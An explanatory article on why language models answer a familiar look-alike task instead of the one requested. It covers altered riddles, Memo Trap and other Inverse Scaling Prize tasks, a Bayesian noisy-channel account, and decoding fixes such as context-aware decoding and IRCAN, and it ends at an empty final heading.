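# When language models do the familiar task instead of the one they were asked to do

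## The task asked for and the familiar task next to it

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, sometimes answer a well-known question instead of the similar one the user typed, even though the two can differ by a single word. In an old riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days, and rides out on Friday, and the listener has to explain how. The answer is that his horse is named Friday. If the last word is changed to "Monday", there is nothing to explain, since Monday comes three days after Friday, but a model may still bring up the horse. Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) use this pair to introduce *The Riddle Riddle*, a study in which all nine models did worse on altered riddles than on genuine ones.

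The *stated task* is the task that the request's wording describes, here explaining an ordinary three-day stay. The *familiar task* is a more common task that closely resembles the stated one but has a different answer, here the riddle about the horse. *Substitution* means doing the familiar task instead of the stated one, and the evidence for it is an answer or procedure that fits the familiar task. Many wrong answers are not substitutions. For example, a model that objects that three days after Friday is Tuesday has attempted the stated task and miscounted.

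### Where the expectation comes from

A language model takes in text and produces more text. Its developers first train it to predict the next word in an enormous body of writing, the *training data*, most of it from the internet, such as news articles, forum posts and computer code. At each point the model assigns probabilities to the possible next words, and the training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers, its weights, so that the word that actually came next gets a higher probability.

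Most current models then go through *instruction tuning*, in which developers train the model to respond to requests in ways that people prefer. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) point out that this phase is much shorter than the first, and they conjecture that next-word prediction therefore does more to shape the basic nature of a model. Their conjecture was about the models of 2023, and developers have since added further training that produces *reasoning models*, which write out a long chain of working before they answer. The extra working gives such a model more chances to take the altered word into account, but also more chances to reason that it should be ignored.

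Favoring familiar text improves next-word prediction. Text that begins with a cowboy riding into town on Friday almost always continues with him leaving on Friday, and with a horse named Friday. A model that gives this continuation a high probability predicts better than one that spreads its probability over all seven days. A model's *prior* is the set of probabilities it assigns because of its training, before it takes account of the particular request. *Task frequency* is how often a task, or text like it, occurs in the training data. A frequent task has a higher prior probability, and the model has also had more practice at it. McCoy and colleagues predicted, from the number of training examples, that models would be more accurate on common procedures than on equally simple rare ones, and they found this in GPT-4.

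*Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes the resulting conflict as one between the information that training has put into the weights and the information in the prompt (the text that the user sends). The two usually agree. In the altered riddle they don't, and the right answer depends largely on how much the word "Monday" should count.

### The odds that the user meant the familiar task

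A sensible reader does not always follow the words. People mistype, misremember and leave things out, and anyone who receives a message has to guess what its writer meant. The simplest account of substitution treats the model as if it made the same guess. There are two hypotheses, that the user means the familiar task and that the user means the stated one, and Bayes' rule gives the odds between them:

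odds for the familiar task = prior odds × (chance of this exact wording if the user means the familiar task ÷ chance of this exact wording if the user means the stated task)

The prior odds are the odds before we consider the exact wording. The fraction in brackets is the *likelihood ratio*, which measures how far the wording favors one hypothesis over the other.

As an invented example, suppose that among people who send a model text about a cowboy, a Friday and a three-day stay, 1,000 mean the standard riddle for every one who means the plain question. Suppose also that anyone who means the plain question always types "Monday", so the bottom of the fraction is 1. The result then depends only on how often someone who means the riddle types "Monday" by mistake.

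| Chance that someone who means the riddle types "Monday" (invented) | Odds, riddle to plain question | Better guess |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1 to 1 | the plain question |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 to 1 | neither |
| 1 in 100 | 10 to 1 | the riddle |

Suppose a million people mean to ask the riddle and a thousand mean to ask the plain question. If one in 10,000 of the riddle-tellers types "Monday" by mistake, there are 100 mistakes against 1,000 people who typed it on purpose, and the model does better to answer the question as written. If one in 100 makes that mistake, there are 10,000 mistakes against the same 1,000, and the model does better to talk about the horse.

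Psychologists of language call this the noisy-channel account of comprehension. *Noisy-channel language comprehension in aphasia* states that the probability that a speaker intended a sentence, given the one the hearer perceived, is proportional to the prior probability of the intended sentence times the chance that it would arrive in that form. Noise includes speech errors, a loud café and lapses of attention. *Constraints on Exchange Edits During Noisy‐Channel Inference* reviews experiments in which people do something like this. Given "The mother gave the candle the daughter", they often supply a missing "to" and report that the daughter received the candle. *A model of rational interlocutors* (2026) works through a case of this type. The literal reading needs no correction, but this gives it only a small advantage because dropping one short word is such a common error. The non-literal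 reading is more probable overall because its higher prior outweighs that advantage.

ChatGPT behaved similarly early on. *Do large language models resemble humans in language use?* (2023) found that it read 74 percent of the implausible sentences non-literally. The figure was 92 percent for those that looked like a plausible sentence with "to" left out, and lower for those that looked like one with "to" added. This fits the calculation if people drop a word more often than they add one.

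A sound calculation of what a writer probably meant can still be wrong in a particular case. Some spelling correctors multiply each candidate word's prior probability by the likelihood of the typo given that word, then choose the word with the highest product. *Context-sensitive Spelling Correction Using Google Web 1T 5-Gram Information* (2012) describes one from 1990 that changed "acress" to "acres" when the writer meant "actress".

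So it is sometimes reasonable to read a request as containing a mistake, and a test that rests on one swapped word may penalize good guessing. In the cowboy's case, someone would not type "Monday" for "Friday" by accident, but someone who half remembers the riddle could easily change the day that looks wrong and spoil the trick without noticing. The pair is therefore less clear-cut than it looks. The prior odds are also uncertain, because they depend on how often users mean the riddle, and its frequency on the internet is only a rough proxy for that.

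Test writers have little control over the prior odds, but they can choose wording that a slip would hardly ever produce. If accidents are independent, two separate changes that each have a 1 in 100 chance of arising by accident have a 1 in 10,000 chance of arising together. In the invented example, this is enough to move the odds from 10 to 1 for the riddle to 10 to 1 against it. Vague wording also causes trouble. One task in McKenzie and colleagues' collection asks for a sequence that alternates between A and B "but ending unexpectedly". They concede that "unexpected" is underspecified, although people had no difficulty with it.

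### When a slip is no longer a good explanation

Models sometimes suggest in their own working that the user made a slip. In *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025) studied reasoning models on altered puzzles and mathematics problems. They named one recurring pattern *input distrust*, in which the model supposes a typo, a translation mistake or another input error and dismisses the condition as stated. They grant that attributing an odd condition to user error is "not inherently incorrect".

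In one of their examples, the altered puzzle came with an explicit statement that it was not a Tower of Hanoi problem (the classic puzzle about moving a stack of discs between pegs), and the model took that statement for a typo. Hardly anybody would type such a statement by accident, so even prior odds of a million to one in favor of the familiar puzzle might not make it the more likely reading. It is therefore hard to see the model's interpretation as a sound estimate of what the user meant.

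Jang and colleagues also tried adding a note that the problem contained no typographical errors and that the instructions held as written. Without the note, Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, solved 30 percent of 34 altered competition problems. With it, the model solved between 36 and 43 percent, depending on which of three versions of the note they used, with margins of error of seven or eight points. It solved 73 percent of the original problems. If the model failed only because it suspected typos, the note should have removed most of the trouble, but it seems to have removed only some. The altered problems may be harder in their own right, so substitution may not account for all of the remaining gap. The note is also good evidence, but not proof, that the text is correct, since a user who has mistyped something may sincerely believe that there are no typos.

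McCoy and colleagues describe another way a model can reach the familiar answer, without any guess about the user. One of their tasks is a cipher that shifts every letter thirteen places along the alphabet. Only one decoded message fits a given input, so how common that message is in English should make no difference. But a neural network seldom assigns a probability of exactly zero to anything, and its grasp of the cipher is imperfect. Several candidate answers therefore remain possible, and the more common text has the advantage. On this view, the model need not represent a suspicion that the user made a mistake; the word "Monday" has too little influence on its answer. McCoy and colleagues use the formula to describe the problem a model has to solve and the behavior one would expect from something that solves it, and do not claim that models actually compute a prior and a likelihood.

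The two routes are hard to tell apart from outside. *A Dual-Task Paradigm to Investigate Sentence Comprehension Strategies in Language Models* (2026) offers a hint, reporting that GPT-4o, o3-mini and o4-mini misread implausible sentences as plausible ones more often when they had to do a second task at the same time. The second task carries no information about whether the writer made a slip, so the extra misreadings must come from the model. One can still call them noise, as the noisy-channel account does with lapses of attention, but it is noise from the model rather than the user. Research on people has not settled the matter either. According to *Constraints on Exchange Edits During Noisy‐Channel Inference*, some accounts place the error in the step from words to meaning, and others in later steps that work on a correct interpretation.

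Fascendini and colleagues consider a broader defense of the models: if texts in the form of a riddle nearly always call for a trick, then expecting one is statistically rational. They reply that calling the behavior rational changes nothing, because the models still fail to evaluate whether the content calls for a trick. The odds formula allows a more exact reply. A task's high frequency justifies high prior odds, which are the first factor in the formula, but it doesn't justify leaving out the second factor.

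### Telling substitution from ordinary error

A wrong answer to an altered request may come from substitution, from the model's inability to do the task asked for, or from a request that nobody could have read as its author intended. Three checks help separate these causes.

First, the wrong answer should be the familiar task's answer. This is strong evidence when the answer is open-ended, because other mistakes are unlikely to produce the same answer. For example, miscounting days would not lead a model to answer that a horse is called Friday. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (Malek, Ge and colleagues, 2025) found that when OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek's R1 failed on edited puzzles, their answers usually matched the original puzzle's answer. A match is much weaker evidence when there are only two options, because every wrong answer is then the familiar one and random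 guessing would pick it half the time. Accuracy well below one half is better evidence, but it can also mislead. In one of McKenzie and colleagues' datasets, the correct answer was always "Yes", so a model that leaned towards "No" for any reason would fail nearly every item. A model can also reach the right answer by the familiar procedure, which can be detected only from its working.

The second check is whether the model can solve a problem that has the same logic but doesn't resemble the familiar one. For the cowboy, one might ask about a parcel that reaches a depot on Friday, waits there three days and leaves on Monday. A model that also gets the parcel wrong may just be bad at counting days. If it gets the parcel right but gives the cowboy a horse called Friday, the resemblance is the likely cause. A retelling that keeps the edited problem's logic but changes its setting is called a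 *context-shifted version*. Every model that Malek and colleagues tested did better on these versions than on the edited puzzles. The comparison depends on the retelling, however, because a new setting can itself make a problem easier or harder.

Third, people should read the request as intended. McKenzie and colleagues required this because more capable models will almost certainly score worse on a set of simple true-or-false questions if the labels are swapped, which shows only that the labels are wrong. They therefore had paid contractors with internet access answer at least 50 examples from each of their eleven prize-winning tasks. The contractors agreed with the intended answers on 98 to 100 percent of the examples.

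Agreement at that level shows that the wording isn't ambiguous, but it doesn't fully rule out that the writer meant the standard riddle and made a mistake. Contractors who know they are labeling a dataset have good reason to take each item as written, whereas most people who send a chatbot the cowboy riddle may want the standard version. The prior odds of a mistake are therefore different for the contractors and the chatbot. This difference stops mattering only when almost no mistake could have produced the wording.

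## Famous quotations with a changed ending

Some prompts ask a model to finish a famous saying with a different word from the usual one. For example, the model is told "Write a quote that ends in the word 'heavy'" and then given "Absence makes the heart grow". If it answers "fonder", this can't be explained as a sensible correction of a typing error, because nobody who wants the usual proverb types that instruction by accident. Memo Trap, a dataset of such prompts, was one of the winners in a contest for tasks on which larger language models do worse than smaller ones.

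### The Inverse Scaling Prize

Language models usually get better at a task as developers use more computation to train them, whether by adding weights or text. *Inverse scaling* means that performance falls as training computation rises. McKenzie and colleagues ran the Inverse Scaling Prize in 2022 and 2023 to collect examples. Entrants submitted at least 300 test items, an argument that the task mattered, and a plot of how GPT-3 models of different sizes performed on it.

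The contest drew 99 submissions over two rounds. Eleven won third prizes of $5,000 each, and no entry won a second prize or the $100,000 grand prize. The organizers explain that many entries showed inverse scaling but gave too little evidence that failing the task would matter outside a test.

Entrants could try ideas on GPT-3 until one worked, so a trend might have reflected a quirk of those models. To check for this, the organizers also used models from Anthropic and DeepMind that entrants couldn't access. Results for Google's PaLM and OpenAI's GPT-4 arrived after the contest closed. The winners are still a selected group. Entrants were deliberately looking for inverse scaling, so eleven successes in 99 attempts are weak evidence of how common it is in ordinary use.

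| Model series | Developer | Number of weights | Training after next-word prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | OpenAI | 124 million to 1.5 billion | none |
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | 350 million to 175 billion | none |
| GPT-3 FeedME | OpenAI | 350 million to 175 billion | on model-written samples that people rated highly |
| OPT | Meta | 125 million to 175 billion | none |
| Gopher | DeepMind | 44 million to 280 billion | none |
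| Chinchilla | DeepMind | 400 million to 70 billion | none |
| Anthropic LM | Anthropic | 1.6 million to 51.5 billion | none |
| Anthropic Context Distilled | Anthropic | 12.6 million to 51.5 billion | to imitate the plain model under a prompt to act as a helpful assistant |
| Anthropic RLHF | Anthropic | 12.6 million to 51.5 billion | to score well with a predictor of human preferences |
| PaLM (added later) | Google | 1 billion to 540 billion | none |
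| GPT-4 and GPT-4 RLHF (added later) | OpenAI | undisclosed | none for the first, early fine-tuning for the second |

In ten of the eleven winning tasks, the organizers computed the probability that the model gave to each of a fixed set of possible answers, usually two, and rescaled these probabilities to add up to 1. The model did not have to write an answer. In an invented example, a model gives the correct ending "heavy." a probability of 2 percent and "fonder." 18 percent, and spreads the other 80 percent over different continuations. After rescaling, the two endings have 10 and 90 percent, and the item counts as wrong. With two possible answers, random guessing would get half the items right.

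This method works even for models too weak to follow an instruction, which is necessary for comparing models across such a range of sizes. However, it doesn't show how often a model would have written the familiar saying. The model in the example would have written something else four times out of five.

### Memo Trap

Alisa Liu and Jiacheng Liu submitted Memo Trap, which has 936 items. A typical item gives a final word, then the opening of a famous saying that normally ends differently. The contractors who checked a sample agreed with the intended answer every time. In one part of the dataset, the memorized text is harmful, such as racist Jim Crow laws, and the request is for a positive statement.

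In most series, accuracy fell steadily from the smallest model to the largest. OPT and PaLM recovered slightly at their largest sizes, but both series started above one half and ended below it. GPT-4 also scored below one half, and lower than every GPT-3 model. The series had different training texts and somewhat different training methods, so McKenzie and colleagues conclude that neither the texts nor the methods are likely to have caused the decline.

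A model could hardly score below one half, which is chance, across hundreds of different sayings unless it favored the usual endings.

It is less clear why small models scored above one half. They may have followed the instruction, but they may also have repeated "heavy" from the prompt, where it appears a few words before the gap. Language models tend to repeat recent words, and a small model that has not memorized the saying could prefer "heavy" for this reason alone. If so, the falling curve would show that models had learned more sayings, not that they had become worse at following instructions. Scores based on two options can't distinguish between these explanations.

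Anthropic's models allow a cleaner comparison because the organizers tested them at 15 points during training, so each model's size and design stay the same and only the amount of text it has processed changes. The small models improved at Memo Trap as training went on, while the large ones improved at first and then got worse. The later decline fits the idea that the large models were memorizing sayings. McKenzie and colleagues also cite Carlini and colleagues (2022), who found that models memorized roughly 19 percent more of the training data when they were ten times larger. Models memorize passages much more readily when they occur many times in the training data, as famous sayings do.

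Adding solved examples to the prompt raised the scores of Anthropic's plain models at every size, but the larger models still did worse than the smaller ones.

McKenzie and colleagues point out that a model might give "fonder" a high probability as part of a longer sentence that does obey the instruction, such as "Absence makes the heart grow fonder and the suitcase heavy". They suggest adding a full stop to each option, so that "fonder." can only be the end of the quotation. The example they print already has full stops, so it is unclear how many items this problem affects. Later researchers avoided it by letting the model write its answer and then checking the last word.

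### Copying a sentence that contains a mistake

Resisting Correction, another winner, tests models on an even simpler task, copying text. The prompt says "Repeat the input", shows a few sentences with exact copies, and then gives a sentence with something odd in it, such as a typo, a plural in place of a singular, or a changed word in a famous quotation. In one item the sentence is "We suspect that larger language models will follow prios over directions", and the model has to choose between "prios" and "priors". A model that chooses "priors" has done the familiar task of writing the sentence as it would normally appear, instead of copying it.

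Small models usually copied the odd word, and larger models more often replaced it with the normal one. Several model series showed signs of recovery at larger sizes, a pattern known as U-shaped scaling, but Chinchilla was the only series whose largest model did better than its smallest. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that larger models' stronger expectation of grammatical sentences is harder to override. They also print a single answer in which GPT-4 corrects the spelling, but the GPT-4 results they received cover five other tasks.

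The decline was steeper in two series that were trained further after next-word prediction, GPT-3 FeedME and Anthropic RLHF. This surprised McKenzie and colleagues, since developers train such models to follow instructions. Perhaps people who rate a model's answers prefer clean sentences and seldom object when it fixes a typo, so training on their ratings encourages repairs. The organizers also note that Anthropic trained its RLHF models on text formatted as dialogue, whereas the contest gave them plain text. This may have affected their scores, but it would not explain the GPT-3 FeedME result.

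Resisting Correction is weaker evidence of substitution than Memo Trap. A typo in the input is probably a slip, and someone copying a sentence for a colleague may well correct it without being asked. The solved examples in the printed item contain no mistakes, so they fit "copy exactly" and "copy, with corrections" equally well. The contractors took every item they checked literally, as people labeling a dataset would. The altered quotations in the dataset raise a similar doubt, because people do misquote things. In Memo Trap, by contrast, the user names the unusual ending in the instruction.

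### Copying by the models of 2026

These results come from older models, most of which had no instruction tuning and none of which was a reasoning model. A brief literature search found only one test of altered quotations on models from 2025 or 2026, a 2025 experiment that used Memo Trap to study longer reasoning. Recent models do have famous texts memorized. When Fascendini and colleagues asked for the original wording of one set of riddles, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each completed 43 percent of them almost word for word. But this doesn't show what the models would do if asked for a different ending.

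In *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy*, Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested exact copying in GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro, the newest models for which the search found copying results. One task was to copy a long string of zeros and ones, and another was to turn a list of measurements from a simulated experiment into a list in the programming language Python. All three models failed on a substantial share of the inputs, and their accuracy on longer inputs often fell well below 50 percent.

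These failures look like the old ones, but the cause seems to be different, because a string of zeros and ones has no famous version for the model to reproduce. Wen and colleagues propose that a model keeps its place by matching the last few symbols it wrote to an earlier stretch of the prompt, then copying the symbol that comes next there. In a repetitive string, many places match. To test this, they repeated a short block until the string was 1,000 symbols long, then flipped some symbols at random. The more of the repetition they left intact, the less often the models made an exact copy. On this account, the model copies from the wrong part of the prompt, and memorized text plays no role.

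*When Copying Is Hard* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested a related problem by asking models to reproduce passages exactly from legal contracts, scientific articles and computer code. Some models kept writing past the end of the passage. Others replaced a word in the middle with a plausible one, the same kind of error as changing "prios" to "priors". The passages were ordinary text with no planted mistakes or altered phrases, so the test can't show whether the plausible words came from more common wording in the training data or from somewhere else.

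Their analysis of one small model, Qwen3-8B, helps explain the remedies other researchers have tried for Memo Trap. At each step, a model gives every possible next word a score. When Qwen3-8B copied correctly, the right word usually scored far above its strongest rival, but the two scores were close when it made a mistake. A small adjustment to the scores might therefore correct many errors. Zhang and colleagues report that a learned adjustment of this type, part of a larger copying method, raised the average rate of exact copies in three small models by about 35 percent relative to the starting rate.

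### Comparing the scores with and without the instruction

Context-aware decoding applies an adjustment to the scores whenever a prompt might conflict with a model's training. *Decoding* is the step that turns the scores into a choice of word. Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, run the model twice at each step, once with the full prompt and once without the part that they want it to take more seriously. In Memo Trap, that part is the instruction. The second run sees only "Absence makes the heart grow" and therefore measures the model's expectation when nobody has asked for a special ending. The method then combines the two scores for each word:

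adjusted score = (1 + *a*) × score with the instruction − *a* × score without it

The number *a* sets the strength of the adjustment, and at zero the model behaves as usual. Suppose "fonder" scores 5 and "heavy" scores 4 with the instruction, and they score 6 and 0 when the instruction is removed. Without the adjustment, the model would answer "fonder". With *a* at 0.5, the adjusted score is 1.5 × 5 − 0.5 × 6 = 4.5 for "fonder" and 1.5 × 4 − 0.5 × 0 = 6 for "heavy", so the model would answer "heavy".

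In this example, the instruction had already lowered the score for "fonder" by 1 point and raised the score for "heavy" by 4. This combined shift of 5 points was too small to overcome the starting gap of 6, so the method enlarges it until "heavy" scores higher. If an instruction doesn't affect the scores, they are the same in both runs and the adjustment changes nothing. So when the method works, the instruction must already have shifted the scores in the right direction.

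In the formula, the scores without the instruction correspond to the prior odds from the cowboy riddle, and the change that the instruction makes corresponds to the likelihood ratio. Context-aware decoding keeps the prior odds unchanged and raises the likelihood ratio to the power 1 + *a*. When *a* is 1, evidence that favored "heavy" by 100 to 1 counts as if it favored it by 10,000 to 1. This helps a model that gives the instruction too little weight, but it makes a model that already weighed the instruction correctly give it too much.

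Shi, Han and colleagues tested eight models on Memo Trap with *a* set to 1. The models wrote their own endings, which had to match the requested word exactly, so the contest's 50 percent baseline does not apply.

| Model | Ordinary decoding (% correct) | Context-aware decoding (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| OPT 13B | 32.5 | 44.5 |
| OPT 30B | 28.4 | 41.0 |
| GPT-Neo 3B | 22.5 | 47.3 |
| GPT-Neo 20B | 37.1 | 57.3 |
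| LLaMA 13B | 23.8 | 57.1 |
| LLaMA 30B | 25.8 | 50.6 |
| FLAN-T5 3B | 69.2 | 72.2 |
| FLAN-T5 11B | 82.0 | 88.7 |

Every model improved with the method, and LLaMA 13B more than doubled its score, but six of the eight still missed at least four items in ten. Without the method, the two FLAN-T5 models, which Google had tuned to follow instructions, did far better than the rest. In Resisting Correction, by contrast, tuned models did worse. Perhaps tuning helps when an instruction names the unusual word and hurts when the unusual word looks like a mistake, but these are different models with different training, so the comparison is only suggestive.

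The ordinary scores do not closely match the contest's trend either, since the larger model did worse in only one of the four pairs, OPT. Two sizes per family are too few to establish a trend, and writing an ending is a different test from choosing between two. Shi, Han and colleagues also tested OPT models ranging from 125 million to 30 billion weights and found that larger models benefited more from their method on Memo Trap, which they take as a sign that larger models rely more on what they have memorized.

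Somebody has to decide which part of the prompt to remove for the second run. This is easy in Memo Trap, where the instruction and the saying are separate, but harder in the altered cowboy riddle, where the word that matters is in the middle of the story and the user will not have marked it.

### Strengthening the neurons that respond to the prompt

*IRCAN* (Shi, Jin and colleagues, 2024) changes the inside of the model instead of its final scores. It looks for the *neurons* (units that each compute one number) that carry the influence of the instruction. It records every neuron's output when the model sees only the opening of the saying, and again when the instruction comes before it. For each neuron in turn, it then moves the output from the first value to the second in 20 small steps and measures how the probability of the correct ending changes. Neurons that raise this probability a lot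 get a high score.

The method repeats this for many items, selects the neurons that consistently score highly, and multiplies their weights by a constant. The researchers tried strengthening only 1 to 16 neurons. With 14 neurons in Meta's LLaMA-2-7B, accuracy rose until the multiplier reached 7, then fell. Strengthening randomly chosen neurons made almost no difference.

LLaMA-2-7B's accuracy on Memo Trap rose from 24.5 to 56.1 percent. The researchers also counted how often each model gave the saying's usual ending, which the contest's scoring could not show. This count separates substitution from other mistakes. The table below gives the figures for LLaMA-3-8B, the newest model they tried on Memo Trap, and the last column is the remainder.

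| LLaMA-3-8B | Requested ending (%) | Usual ending (%) | Something else (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 20.3 | 53.3 | 26.4 |
| With context-aware decoding | 39.7 | 36.0 | 24.3 |
| With IRCAN | 47.8 | 20.7 | 31.6 |
| With both | 54.4 | 16.8 | 28.8 |

In about two thirds of its wrong answers, the unmodified model gave the quotation's usual ending. Since the model wrote its own endings, this is strong evidence of substitution. IRCAN removed more than half of these substitutions, but other mistakes became slightly more common.

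Of the five unmodified models, LLaMA-3-8B had the lowest accuracy and gave the usual ending most often. Shi, Jin and colleagues attribute this to its much larger training set. It is about the same size as LLaMA-2-7B, so the number of weights can't explain the difference, but Meta also changed other things between the two generations. The result agrees with what happened to Anthropic's large models late in their training.

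IRCAN has limitations. It needs the correct answers to find the right neurons, and the researchers chose the number of neurons and the multiplier on one half of Memo Trap before testing on the other half, so they knew in advance what kind of conflict to expect. It also barely helped one of the five models, Google's Gemma-2B, which went from 23.2 to 24.7 percent. The researchers say that the method rarely affects a model's general ability, and most of their benchmark scores did stay about the same. But LLaMA-3-8B's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, dropped from 50.7 to 36.9 percent, and LLaMA-2-13B's fell by almost half.

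### When the prompt and the memory agree

Most requests don't set the prompt against the model's memory, but context-aware decoding adjusts the scores anyway, which can introduce an error. Suppose, as another invented example, that somebody asks for the capital of France and supplies a document that says it is Paris but also mentions Lyon several times. With the document, "Paris" scores 7 and "Lyon" 5. Without it, they score 6 and 1. With *a* at 1, "Paris" gets 14 − 6, or 8, and "Lyon" gets 10 − 1, or 9. The model now answers "Lyon", which is wrong, because the method favors the word that the document raised the most, and "Paris" already scored high without the document.

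Yuan, Yang and colleagues (2024) had already warned of this problem in *Discerning and Resolving Knowledge Conflicts through Adaptive Decoding with Contextual Information-Entropy Constraint*. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries with supporting documents, context-aware decoding lowered FLAN-T5 3B's share of exact answers from 46.0 to 38.9 percent. It made almost no difference to LLaMA-2-13B and helped OPT 6.7B considerably, so the damage seems to depend on the model.

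Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) test this more directly in *Mitigating Context-Memory Conflicts in LLMs through Dynamic Cognitive Reconciliation Decoding*. They built a dataset of questions with documents, left the facts in some documents intact, and replaced the key fact in others with a false one of the same type. The correct answer was always the one in the document. The table gives the accuracy of four models under ordinary decoding and then under context-aware decoding, again with *a* at 1.

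| Model | Fact intact (% correct) | Fact replaced (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 78.1 → 82.0 | 53.8 → 72.9 |
| Llama 2 13B | 81.5 → 83.1 | 65.7 → 77.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | 77.5 → 70.7 | 58.3 → 66.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 75.9 → 22.9 | 56.4 → 49.7 |

On the intact documents, the average loss was 13.6 points, but almost all of it came from Mistral 7B. Both Llama 2 models gained. Mistral 7B also got worse on the replaced facts, where the method should have helped. An adjustment this strong may have damaged its answers whether or not there was a conflict.

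The evidence from three standard question-answering datasets is more consistent. Zhou and colleagues treat these as cases where conflict is rare, and context-aware decoding lowered the accuracy of all four models on all three. Some losses were small, such as 1.6 points for Llama 2 7B on Natural Questions. Others were severe, such as Llama 3 8B's drop from 88.6 to 55.8 percent on TriviaQA. None of these datasets contains altered proverbs, but leaving the method on to catch the occasional altered request would risk similar losses on ordinary ones.

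Zhou and colleagues' own method tries to detect a conflict between the document and the model's memory before it intervenes. It measures the model's *attention* to the document, meaning how strongly the document's words feed into the computation of the next word. A small classifier uses these measurements to predict whether there is a conflict. If it predicts one, the model uses a version of context-aware decoding whose strength varies with the attention measurements. Otherwise, the model answers as usual.

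Llama 3 8B then scored 73.8 percent on the replaced facts and 85.0 percent on the intact ones, better than ordinary decoding on both. The gain on intact facts must come from documents that the classifier flagged as conflicts, because when it correctly predicts agreement, the answer is the same as under ordinary decoding. One explanation is that an intact document can still contradict the model when the model's memory is wrong, and giving the document extra weight would then help.

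The approach depends on the classifier, which was correct about 85 percent of the time for Llama 2 7B. Replacing its predictions with random ones cut the model's accuracy from 81.1 to 71.5 percent. The classifier also needs training examples labeled as conflicts or agreements. When the researchers trained it on another dataset, Llama 2 7B's accuracy fell to 76.9 percent. They did not try it on Memo Trap, where the classifier would have to recognize a conflict between an instruction and a proverb instead of one between a document and a fact.

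## Rounding, negation and other tasks with an easier look-alike

The familiar task can be a common procedure, such as rounding to a given number of decimal places, as well as one that involves a memorized text. In Sig Figs, a task Gabriel Recchia submitted to the Inverse Scaling Prize, models have to round to a given number of significant figures instead. One item reads "Express 93786.33378597 to 2 significant digits", and the answer choices are 94000 and 93786.33. On items like this, the larger models in most series usually chose the number rounded to decimal places, here 93786.33.

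### A correct answer to a different question

Significant digits start at the first nonzero digit. The first two here are 93, and the 7 that follows rounds them up to 94, which gives 94000. Decimal places start after the decimal point. The first two are .33, and the next digit is another 3, so they stay the same. The answer 93786.33 is therefore correct for rounding to two decimal places, but the task asked for two significant digits.

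A model that couldn't round at all should choose about evenly between the two answers. McKenzie and colleagues report that every model series started at about the level of guessing. OPT and Chinchilla stayed there, PaLM fell and then recovered strongly, and the other series dropped well below it. They compare this to attribute substitution, a bias in which people answer an easier question in place of a hard one without noticing.

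The test can't fully establish that the models were rounding, though. A model that picked whichever option looked more like the original number would score just as badly, because 93786.33 repeats its first seven digits and 94000 repeats only one. Using a number such as 93786.338, and offering both 93786.33 and 93786.34 as options, would distinguish the two explanations, because only correct rounding to two decimal places gives 93786.34.

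Some users may write "significant digits" when they mean decimal places, so the familiar reading is not absurd. But the contractors who checked the dataset agreed with the intended answers 99.5 percent of the time.

### Negated questions, broken patterns and redefined symbols

Three other winning tasks have a similar structure.

| Task | Example | Stated task's answer | Familiar task's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
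| NeQA | "A beagle is not a type of ___?" | pigeon | dog |
| Pattern Match Suppression | Continue A, B, A, B, A as six symbols that alternate "but ending unexpectedly" | A | B |
| Redefine | "Redefine π as 462", then give the first digit of π | 4 | 3 |

Zhengping Zhou and Yuhui Zhang made the NeQA dataset by inserting "not" after "is" in existing multiple-choice questions, which reverses the right answer. Small models did about as well as guessing. Many model series fell below 50% accuracy once their training passed roughly 10²² arithmetic operations, and most did worst at their largest size. GPT-3 FeedME's accuracy fell and then recovered as model size increased.

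In Pattern Match Suppression, by Tomasz Korbak, almost every model continued the pattern almost every time. The smallest models in most series got a few items right. Among the larger ones, only the two GPT-4 models and GPT-3 FeedME scored above zero. The instruction to end "unexpectedly" is vague and allows other endings, since a C would surprise a reader at least as much as a second A in a row. The scoring hides this problem because it compares only A and B, but a model that wrote its own answer could reasonably end with something else.

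On Redefine, by Xudong Shen, the smallest model in every series scored above one half. The trends were noisy, but the largest model in each series did worse than the smallest, and more than half of the series ended at or below chance. In *Pitfalls of Scale*, Stringli, Lymperaiou and colleagues (2025) redefined physical constants and units of measure. As models got larger, their accuracy fell and their false confidence rose. The prompting strategy and answer format affected the results, but models still anchored to memorized values.

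### Three stages

McKenzie and colleagues attribute the results on Sig Figs, NeQA and Pattern Match Suppression to a *distractor task*, an easier task that is either a step in the stated one or closely resembles it. A small model can do neither task and guesses. A larger model learns the easier task and confidently gives that task's answer. An even larger model may also learn the stated task, and its performance would then recover, producing U-shaped scaling.

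In a two-choice test, the wrong answer to a negated question is the right answer to the ordinary one. Suppose a model gets 90 percent of ordinary questions right and ignores the word "not". When asked what a beagle is not, it will choose "dog" over "pigeon", and it will make the same mistake on 90 percent of the negated questions, scoring 10 percent. A model that didn't know the answers would guess and score about 50 percent, so a model that scores 10 percent must know facts such as what a beagle is.

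Zhang, Yasunaga and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Positive Scaling*, put this into a formula for NeQA:

accuracy on negated questions = *f* × *n* + (1 − *f*) × (1 − *n*)

*f* is the model's accuracy on the ordinary questions, and *n* is the probability that it treats a negated question differently from the ordinary one. The first term covers cases where the model has the ordinary answer right and reverses it. The second covers cases where it has the ordinary answer wrong and fails to reverse it, so it is right by luck. The figures below are invented.

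| What the model can do | *f* | *n* | Accuracy on negated questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither task | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| Only the familiar task | 90% | 0% | 10% |
| Both tasks | 90% | 95% | 86% |

Under the formula, accuracy is below one half whenever *f* is above one half and *n* is below one half. Every improvement in answering ordinary questions lowers the score on negated ones while *n* is below one half, and raises it once *n* is above one half.

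### Measuring the two skills separately

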